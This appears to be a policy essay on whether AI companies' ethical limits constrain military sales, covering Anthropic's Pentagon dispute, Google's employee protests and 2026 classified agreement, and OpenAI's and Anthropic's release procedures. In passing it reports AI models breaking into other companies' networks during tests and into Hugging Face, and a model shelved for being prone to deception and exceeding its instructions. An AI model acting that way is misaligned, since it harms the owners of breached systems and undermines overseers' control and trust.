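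In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) searched 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025 and found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16. In 2024 the site used "safe" and related words 687 times and "ethics" seven times. Wilfley and colleagues argue that talk of safety favours technical and compliance staff over social scientists and the people whom AI affects, which is plausible. They also conclude that there was significant ethics washing, but a company that hardly mentions ethics is not using that word as cover. The cover would have to be "safety", and word counts cannot show whether OpenAI's safety work changed what it sold.

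Heidy Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, objects to companies forecasting their own risks, and not only because of the conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured dangers that help the seller, such as an AI arms race. Predicting an arms race also gives the Pentagon a reason to buy. Khlaaf doubts that these companies are fit to design guardrails at all, given that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

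Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, saw the 2025 contracts as a sign of how closely the companies and the Pentagon work together. She told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. In her view, Anthropic's and OpenAI's red lines are hard to believe because the companies announced them long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems".

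The timing is a poor argument against Anthropic, whose Pentagon usage policy always banned lethal autonomous warfare. The term "autonomous systems" is also broad and can include a drone that delivers supplies. The contracts list autonomous systems with intelligence analysis and cybersecurity as areas where the companies might refine their models. Goodfriend's point about closeness is harder to answer, because a company whose engineers work with the military every day has good reason to interpret its own red lines narrowly. OpenAI replied that its signed agreement contains the limits it announced, including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

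Anthropic's published "constitution" for Claude gives the critics a better example. The 79-page document, described in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But Anthropic wrote it for the models it offers to the public, and told *TIME* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. Abiri calls the whole ethical apparatus "a feature of the consumer experience".

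That slightly overstates the evidence, because Claude Gov has some of the same protections as the commercial model. Still, Anthropic has published the rules for its commercial model but no equivalent document for the model the military uses. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* found a similar gap between Anthropic's published usage policy for governments and its work for the Pentagon.

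### What the replies establish

Anthropic kept two of its published limits despite the expense. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports that the company told a court the government's ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. Schneier on Security calls Amodei's stance "primarily posturing", because Anthropic knew what it was getting into when it took the Pentagon's money and became a partner of Palantir. That is a fair criticism of how Anthropic came to be in this position, but a company that was only posturing would probably have dropped the limits once they became so expensive.

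Critics can point to what Anthropic gave up. In late 2025 the Pentagon told it to remove every usage restriction, and the company agreed to drop most of them. It kept two that, by Amodei's estimate, affected about 1% of uses. Anthropic seems to have had a couple of commitments it would accept losses to keep and many more it was willing to bargain away. The American Conservative complains that the public fight has distracted people from the military work Claude is used for within the limits.

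Defenders of internal staff also argue that there would be fewer limits without them, and the usual example is Google. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), an employee revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, led the company in 2018 to announce that it would not renew the contract and to publish principles against AI for weapons. But this limit came from a protest, so it is little evidence of what an official ethics process can do, and Green notes that Google was pursuing new defence contracts within a few years.

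Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns critics against the opposite mistake of treating ethics as only company boards and public relations. People still need moral arguments to decide what the law should forbid. Independent assessors would also need much of the expertise that company safety teams have now.

Company limits could still do harm by making legislation seem unnecessary. People at Silicon Valley ethics events routinely describe self-regulation as a way to hold off the government, according to research that Green cites. The Pentagon dispute seems to have had the opposite effect, at least on public argument. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei used the dispute to call on Congress to set guardrails. Rosen thinks it has made the gap in the rules impossible to ignore. Anthropic drew attention to the gap because it publicly kept its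 limits and the customer objected, whereas a company that quietly gave way would have drawn much less.

### Public rules in place of company rules

Abiri wants "legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics" to decide whether AI may pick out targets for bombing, rather than one chief executive acting on conscience. Apart from the treaties, this is close to Michael's view. Khlaaf also shares AFPI's fear of the supplier. When xAI's Grok praised Hitler in 2025 after the company changed its standing instructions, she took it as proof that a developer can push a model towards any view. In comments that the AI Now Institute republished, she said this gave companies "far too much control over our military systems". Neither she nor AFPI wants the armed forces to rely on a company's word, but AFPI worries about a company that withholds its model on principle, while Khlaaf worries about one that tampers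 with its model or never tests it properly.

Michael and Khlaaf disagree about whether adequate public rules already exist. Michael thinks they do, and trusts commanders to follow them. Khlaaf thinks the Pentagon is weakening its own checks. She said it had recently halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and had made the 2025 awards faster than testing and risk assessment normally allow. Hegseth's memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas where the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers". Khlaaf wants the Pentagon to keep independent assessment, which she calls an existing core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, wants regulation and oversight at every stage, from buying and training a system to deploying it. It considers even the Biden administration's rules inadequate.

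Rosen blames the institutions more than either party to the dispute. She argues that the gaps in the rules are older than this administration, and that companies tried to fill them with usage policies because no clear public framework existed. Contracts are a poor substitute for such a framework. OpenAI negotiated its safeguards hurriedly, in private and without oversight from Congress. Neither its agreement nor Anthropic's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. The argument over fully autonomous weapons also does not cover software that suggests targets to human operators, which armed forces have already used in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. These omissions are unsurprising, since a contract reflects what its two parties care about, and the people under surveillance or near the targets had no part in the negotiations.

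Legislation would work well with the Pentagon's preferred clause, "any lawful use". If Congress banned the bulk analysis of purchased data about Americans, the clause would exclude it in every supplier's contract at once, and no company would have to risk its business to keep the limit. Michael could hardly object to such a law on democratic grounds. But government lawyers would usually be the first to interpret it, often in secret, which is a good reason to also want independent assessors with access to the systems.

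The Internet Governance Project would keep company limits and support them with law. It argues that developers know their systems best and often add safeguards before governments do, but that a rival willing to accommodate the customer can immediately undercut a careful company. It proposes rewarding companies that maintain meaningful standards, protecting them from retaliation, and making it less attractive to give in to government pressure. Michael would presumably reject this, because unelected companies would still set the limits, now with legal protection.

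Abiri objects instead that a company can publish its rules without gaining any authority from the people they affect. He proposes that the public help write them. Anthropic tried something like this in 2023, when it and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half, and a model trained on them showed less bias on nine social measures while performing equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Rules for military use would be much harder to write this way, because the participants would have to judge uses that the government keeps secret.

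## Whether employees can stop a military sale: Google from 2018 to 2026

People who believe that staff can restrain an AI company usually cite Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018. Google is also the best place to check whether staff could repeat that success, because its employees have campaigned against military work on and off for eight years, and the chief executive they petitioned, Sundar Pichai, has held the job throughout.

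### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied image-recognition software that flagged objects in the footage, such as vehicles, for a person to examine. The company called this work non-offensive, but analysts study drone footage partly to find targets. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the project as part of the Pentagon's "targeting workflows".

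Most employees first heard of the contract in February 2018, when colleagues discussed it on an internal mailing list. The news site Gizmodo reported it in March. Roughly 4,000 employees then signed a letter telling Pichai that Google should not be in "the business of war", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Gizmodo counted about a dozen resignations. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not seek another contract when the current one ended in March 2019.

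Google therefore finished the work it had agreed to do and lost only the follow-on work. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, though leaked emails showed that the sales team hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. The employees had stopped Google from selling to Maven again, but the Pentagon still got its software from other contractors. According to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, these included Palantir and, until recently, Anthropic.

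### The AI Principles and the review behind them

Pichai published Google's AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. They listed general aims and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. The two that mattered most for military and intelligence customers were weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance tools that violated "internationally accepted norms". The other two were technologies likely to cause overall harm and those that broke widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

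The pledges still allowed a lot of military business. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The words "principal purpose" also made it easier to sell general-purpose products, because a language model's principal purpose is not to injure people, even if an officer uses one to plan an air strike. Staff could use the pledges to argue against a targeting system, but they had a weaker case against a general-purpose model that could also be used for targeting.

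By the end of 2018 Google had set up three levels of review to apply the principles. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment of a product or deal, and a group of senior specialists advised on harder questions. A council of executives decided the most difficult cases, and the specialists could influence its decisions.

The reviews changed what Google sold. The company carried out more than 100 in the first six months and decided to hold back a general-purpose facial recognition service. In October 2018 it dropped its bid for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon computing contract. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have, so it is hard to tell how much the principles mattered. In 2021 Reuters reported that reviewers had turned away a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide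 who should get a loan.

The clearest military case came in 2026, after Google had dropped its pledges. That January, the company entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that would let commanders direct drone swarms by voice. Later stages of the contest covered "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". Google's entry was among those that succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by UAS Vision as *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. Google told the government the reason was "resourcing". A spokesperson later said the company wanted to concentrate on work where its models were most effective, and did not answer questions about the review.

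If the records that Bloomberg saw are accurate, an ethics review can still end a military project at Google. Several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed, so Google's staff do not all agree about such projects. Anthropic, which also had ethical reservations about autonomous weapons, reached the opposite conclusion about the same project and applied for the contest. It had decided that its entry did not cross Amodei's red lines and would help with testing the technology. The Pentagon did not select it.

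Google also sought outside advice, announcing an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in late March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year. Thousands of employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Others objected to a member who ran a drone company. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. Staff had again made executives retreat, this time from a body meant to provide ethical scrutiny. They did not lose much, because the council would have had no power over sales, but Google never replaced it with an outside body that had such power.

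### Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon Web Services signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular parts of the government. Employees who opposed Nimbus after 2021 were asking their company to break a contract, whereas those who opposed Maven had only needed to persuade Google not to renew one.

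Objections needed to come before Google signed the contract, and the company's own advisers raised them then. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Google's lawyers and policy staff had warned, months before the deal, that Israel could use the services in human rights violations, including in the West Bank. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired, recommended that Google withhold its AI tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers. The contract Google signed left it little freedom to withhold them.

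Google says that Nimbus is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence. Training materials leaked to The Intercept in 2022 showed that Israeli departments, including the Ministry of Defense, could use its tools for face detection and object tracking. Both accounts can be true, because Google may have designed the service for ordinary office work without having a practical way to limit the ministry to that use.

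Google also treated protesters much more harshly than it had in 2018. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at offices in New York and California, and the company fired more than two dozen people. The campaign group behind the protests put the eventual total at about 50. Google said the protesters had disrupted work and physically impeded colleagues. The Maven campaigners had done neither, and had mostly written letters. The dismissals therefore don't prove that Google would have fired people for signing a petition, but they may have deterred employees from organising one.

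In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed an internal letter. The signatories, roughly 5% of the laboratory's staff, asked leaders to investigate whether armed forces were using DeepMind's work, to cut off any that were, and to create a body to prevent such use in future. TIME reported in August that the signatories had received no meaningful response.

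DeepMind staff had particular reason to expect limits on military work. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that the laboratory's technology would not be used for military or weapons purposes. In 2018 DeepMind and its founders, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. The new principles still call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they do not name any use that Google will always refuse. Hassabis has argued that the company needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail.

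Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind over its Pentagon work, disputes Hassabis's assurance to staff that the principles had not changed. He argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that a promise to weigh benefits against harms is not a principle, because a company can always convince itself that the benefits are larger. The 2018 text did contain a similar balancing test, so Hassabis had some basis for claiming continuity. But its bans on weapons and surveillance were separate from that test. Employees could once object to a product simply because it was a weapon, but now they have to show that it would do more harm than good.

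### The classified agreement of 2026

In February 2026, as the Pentagon threatened Anthropic for keeping its limits, Google employees tried to stop their company from accepting "any lawful use". Turner's account of the campaign is partisan but unusually detailed, and other reporting supports much of it.

Turner thought Google could ignore the resignations of a hundred ordinary engineers but not those of a few stars, and so focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. In March, Dean joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in signing a court brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

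The brief seems to have added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about Google. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that they were reluctant to rely on the company because it had walked away from Maven and might do so again. Staff protest still made Google look like a risky supplier eight years later, and it presumably also gave the company's sales staff a reason to prove that Google had changed.

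Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal to give staff a formal role. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body to advise on sensitive contracts. Google's cloud business would get two of the seats, and a review could delay a deal by at most ten days. Pichai could overrule the body, but an annual report to AI staff would disclose that he had, so the plan relied on embarrassment rather than a veto. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff in April. Turner offered to fly to London to answer their questions but never learned whether they had assessed it.

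Meanwhile, senior managers kept telling worried employees that Google would not sign such a deal. On 27 April, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). They argued that Google could not monitor its models on isolated networks, which would leave "trust us" as the only guardrail, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

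Google signed the same day without telling its staff, who learned of the agreement from news stories shared in group chats. The closest thing to an announcement was a note in an internal newsletter, in which Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, supported the industry's "consensus" on lawful use but did not mention a deal. Negotiations were so far advanced that the letter almost certainly came too late to change the outcome.

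The Information reported the terms of the agreement, which Reuters could not verify when it relayed them in The Jerusalem Post. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", including on the classified networks where it plans missions and selects targets. Both sides agree that the models are not meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. But the agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

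Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Bullock also thought that Google would have to remove a safeguard that prevented a lawful use, and some surveillance and autonomous targeting can be lawful. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The public has seen only parts of both agreements, so this comparison could change. On the available wording, Google obtained less than OpenAI had two months earlier, even though a large group of its employees was asking for more.

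Google defends the agreement as "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Its spokesperson stressed that the company was giving the Pentagon access to its existing models, not building special ones, and that it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Selling general access helps to explain how Google could withdraw from the drone contest in February and sign the agreement in April. Its ethics reviewers work project by project. They could see what the drone software was for, but a contract for any lawful purpose gave them no particular use to assess, and Google will not learn of most uses later.

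### What staff did next

The April letter had about a thousand signatures within a week, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. The researcher also said that many colleagues still did not know about the deal. Google did not reopen the deal.

A few people left. Turner resigned soon after the signing, as did René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, who wrote that Google's management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, stopped work the day after the announcement by taking sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left the same month because, he said, Google seemed unable to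 veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and appeared to know little about them (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese summary of BBC interviews). Google told the BBC that it reviews all such contracts against its AI principles and has safe channels for employees to raise concerns.

Liguori won a real concession. DeepMind's employment contracts barred staff from disparaging the company for the rest of their lives, and she publicly broke that rule. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after they leave. The change may bring more information to the public, but Google lost no customers by making it.

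DeepMind's London staff have tried to form a union, in large part because of the company's military work. In May 2026, two unions asked Google to recognise them on behalf of around 1,000 people (Fortune, 2026). Google declined to do so voluntarily and offered talks through a mediator (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). On 12 November, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot. WIRED saw the application, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official complained that Google had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

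The organisers want staff to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), DeepMind replies that it would only have to bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay. DeepMind's position is legally sound, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers pay, hours and holidays. British law also protects strikes only when they concern matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work, so a strike over who Google's customers are would be open to legal challenge. Even if the union wins everything it asked for and an employee refuses to work on a military project, Google could give the work to someone else.

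### Why pressure worked once

Four explanations of the change since 2018 are common, and all of them have some support.

The simplest explanation is money, since Maven was a small contract and the military market for AI is now large, but the size of a single contract explains little. The agreement that Google amended in April had a ceiling of $200 million, which is trivial for a company whose parent, Alphabet, is worth about $3.5 trillion. In 2018 Google also gave up its chance at the JEDI contract, which was worth fifty times that ceiling.

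The size of the whole defence market explains more. More than 1.3 million defence personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform, in its first five months (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*), and a supplier excluded from military work could lose far more than one contract. Google's internal revenue forecasts would show how much this mattered, as would a dispute over a small military customer with little prospect of growth. If Google gave way to its staff in that dispute, its executives were probably responding to the money at stake in the larger deals.

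Politics had also changed since 2018. A company that left Maven then risked losing some future contracts, but in 2026 the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Google was also fighting the US government's monopoly claims, which Turner thinks made executives more cautious. By late April, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google would have been almost alone in refusing. These pressures help explain why Google signed that month and accepted such weak terms.

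The threat to Anthropic cannot explain the whole decline, because much of the decline came before it. Google signed Nimbus in 2021 and fired the protesters in 2024, under a different US administration and in a dispute about a different country. It removed its pledges eleven months before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" clauses. This order of events suggests that Google's leaders had already decided they wanted this kind of business, and that the threat to Anthropic then made it much harder to insist on conditions. If the courts take away the government's power to punish suppliers and Google still asks for no binding limits in a future negotiation, fear of punishment was not the main reason.

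Former employees stress tighter control over staff as the explanation. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company learned from the episode and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Maven's opponents had found each other on those lists. Liguori says moderators deleted news articles she posted about Nimbus if they contained the word "genocide", on the grounds that it was aggressive.

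The petitions partly fit this account. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in the spring of 2018 and around 190,000 at the end of 2025, so roughly one in 20 signed the Maven letter and one in 190 signed the letter of April 2026. Large petitions are evidently still possible at Google, since union leaders delivered one to Pichai in July 2026 with 4,500 signatures, asking for protection from layoffs (ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026)). The layoff petition had union backing and concerned everyone's income, while the military letter had a few weeks at most to gather signatures and many people never heard of it. It is also possible that fewer employees now object to military work. An anonymous staff poll would help settle this, but nobody has published one.

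Finally, employees may have become easier to replace. Laura Nolan says layoffs across the industry have weakened their position, and that companies hope AI will do some engineers' jobs. This is less true of the people who build the models. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has not had layoffs in years and worries about losing researchers, whom it would struggle to replace while the technology is moving fast.

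These researchers may have had the power to stop the sale and not used it. Turner's plan depended on Dean telling Pichai, before Google signed the contract, that he would leave if it did. Turner does not believe Dean made this threat, though only Dean and Pichai would know for certain. Dean left in August, on the day Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with Dean's pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the Pentagon. Dean resigned after the contract was in place and did not state his reasons, so his resignation gave Google nothing to negotiate about.

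The employees who did resign over the agreement also left one at a time, after Google had signed it. In 2018, employees resigned while Google was still deciding whether to renew. Testing whether scarce researchers can stop a sale would require several of them to credibly threaten to leave while the company could still decline the sale. To do that in 2026, Google's researchers would have needed to know that the company was about to sign, but their managers were telling them it would not.

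## What safety teams and ethics boards have the power to block

Google's researchers could not stop the 2026 agreement partly because nobody had to consult them before the company signed it. A committee with a formal place in the approval process would at least learn of a sale in time to object. OpenAI and Anthropic both have written procedures for deciding whether to release a model, but it is much less clear how they decide whether to sell one to an army.

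### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules on severe risks, the group studies the test results for each release the rules cover, judges whether the safeguards are adequate and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may accept any remaining risk. Leaders can also decide without the group's participation, because it has no power to "filibuster".

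The same leaders appoint the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and the leaders decide whether to reappoint them. A company spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* said the short terms balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". One-year terms also let the leaders replace a persistent objector without dismissing anyone.

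OpenAI's board of directors can reverse executives' decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and demand information. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* made this an independent committee led by Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee's other members at the time included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. The directors can therefore veto releases, but they rely on the company's leaders to brief them on the safety tests.

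Other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI limits this for "highly sensitive information", which would presumably cover most of what they might ask about a classified project.

The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). In its 2025 framework, OpenAI anticipated updating the document before any model reached the highest risk level. By August 2026 the company was rewriting it (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

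Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version that applied for most of 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer both had to agree that a model was safe enough to deploy. Before deploying it, they had to share their reasons with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect directors and whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The officer therefore had more power than OpenAI gives its advisory group. But the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, so the arrangement gave ordinary staff little check on executives. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

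### Whether a military contract goes to the same people

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, and contains nothing about reviewing military sales or contracts.

It would also miss much of what worries people about such contracts, because the risks it covers are large-scale hacking, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A surveillance programme could follow millions of people for years without any such incident. An autonomous weapon comes closer to being covered, because "loss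 of control" includes a model acting on its own in a way that would be murder if a person did it. But that category concerns models that people cannot reliably direct or shut down, and a weapon that attacks the kind of target its commander chose would be working as intended.

A company could obey both California's act and the EU's AI Act without its safety committee reviewing a Pentagon contract. California's act excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

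The Safety Advisory Group might still become involved if the military wanted a new model. OpenAI may reassess a model covered by the EU act if further training materially changes what it can do. A contract that gives the Pentagon access to an existing model changes only the customer, and that customer might even count as a safeguard under OpenAI's rules. The Preparedness Framework's examples of ways to reduce misuse include "trusted customer relationships" and special usage policies that reserve the most dangerous capabilities for trusted users. A defence ministry whose staff all have security clearances would be an obvious candidate for trusted status.

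OpenAI did not name any internal body that approved its February agreement with the Pentagon. Safety work may well have delayed a military sale, since the company had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready. The company did not say whether safety staff made the decision to wait or executives made it on their advice. OpenAI has also had principles for judging government deals since July, but neither the February announcement nor the Frontier Governance Framework gives the Safety Advisory Group a vote on those deals.

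Anthropic's 2025 policy made the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for reviewing major contracts, but only for consistency with that policy, which was about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare were in its separate usage policy. The company's published terms allow it to relax the usage policy for a government customer if the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The terms do not specify who makes that judgement. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop the two bans, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

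### Releases held back in 2026

The release procedures have had visible effects. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied the speed of OpenAI's work to better monitoring, security and alignment. The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra after requiring stronger safeguards.

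Four weeks later OpenAI cancelled the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

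This is good evidence that safety staff can affect a release. The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks it "negligent and naive" to let any private company make it, since the next one might have weaker scruples or more to lose. Jackson wants governments to assess models before release. Michael had objected to Anthropic's limits on similar grounds, although he thought that company too strict.

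Anthropic's leadership made the decision to delay its models. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because smaller-scale research would continue.

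Neither company's delay stopped a military sale. A company that pauses general release can still supply selected customers, and governments are often among the first.

The public record contains no case of a safety team or ethics board at OpenAI or Anthropic stopping a defence contract. The closest case at any large AI developer is Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's drone contest.

Releases are easier to hold back than contracts. The safety team can test a model and point to a result, while the likely harm from a contract depends on what the customer later does with the model, which nobody at the company can measure. A delayed release also costs the company less than it appears to. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but said it would keep the same base model and train better versions from it, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. By contrast, a government that loses a bidder may sign with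 another company. No customer had a contractual right to GPT-6.1 Astra, or the means to punish OpenAI for withholding it.

OpenAI's most recent description of its safety work, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), follows the same pattern. It divides the work into three stages in the life of a model (research, internal deployment and external deployment), and choosing customers is not one of them.

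### What makes a seller walk away

If no committee has to approve a military sale, a lot depends on how much ethics matters to the executives who approve it. Bowne (2023) asked executives about this in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. Bowne, a lawyer serving in the US armed forces, invited 370 US firms whose AI products might be useful to the Pentagon to take a survey. Of these, 111 completed it, and Bowne then interviewed 15 of the respondents. They included chief executives, sales directors and heads of defence programmes, at companies ranging from start-ups with fewer than ten employees to some of the largest technology firms in the world.

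Nearly all the interviewees discussed ethics, but none called the military's use of AI an absolute "deal breaker". One said that contract clauses giving the government unlimited rights to the firm's technology "would absolutely be a deal breaker", and others complained about slow and confusing purchasing rules. For nearly all the firms, ethics mattered much less than these business concerns.

Some firms did have limits. Several start-ups would not supply technology for lethal uses even with a person in control, though most of the interviewees would. An interviewee from a large firm said it would not supply products with a uniquely military purpose, and compared this to supplying cars but not tanks. The firm would happily sell a general computer-vision service, and if the customer wanted to train it for a drone, the interviewee said, "that's up to you". This limit suits a seller of general-purpose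 technology because it excludes almost nothing the company already makes.

A few interviewees treated ethics as a business risk. One worried that a firm whose AI had been used to kill, even indirectly through intelligence work, would lose its commercial customers. An ethics team at such a firm would have some influence, but only as long as those customers cared how its AI was used.

The study probably understates the objections. Firms that wanted nothing to do with the military had little reason to answer, and a quarter of those that did answer earned at least 70% of their revenue from the Pentagon. Bowne got far more replies through LinkedIn than by email. Participants said this was because LinkedIn showed them the researcher's background, which would have shown that Bowne was in the military. Bowne warns against generalising beyond the sample. The interviews took place before OpenAI and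 Anthropic began selling to the Pentagon, and none of them was with safety staff. They do show how the executives on the other side of the argument thought. A safety researcher's moral objection would have competed with concerns these executives took more seriously.

### Outside advice at Axon

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018 that included outsiders such as academics and people with experience of policing. Axon consulted the board on products still in development. The board could advise the company and publish its views, but it had no veto. In 2019 it recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed.

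In the spring of 2022 Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones for use in schools, which went well beyond the trial the board had rejected.

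The board members had known about the announcement early enough to object. Nine of them, most of the board, wrote in their resignation statement that they had pleaded with Axon to pull back. Axon did not have to follow the board's advice, and Smith paused the project only amid public criticism, as the nine were leaving.

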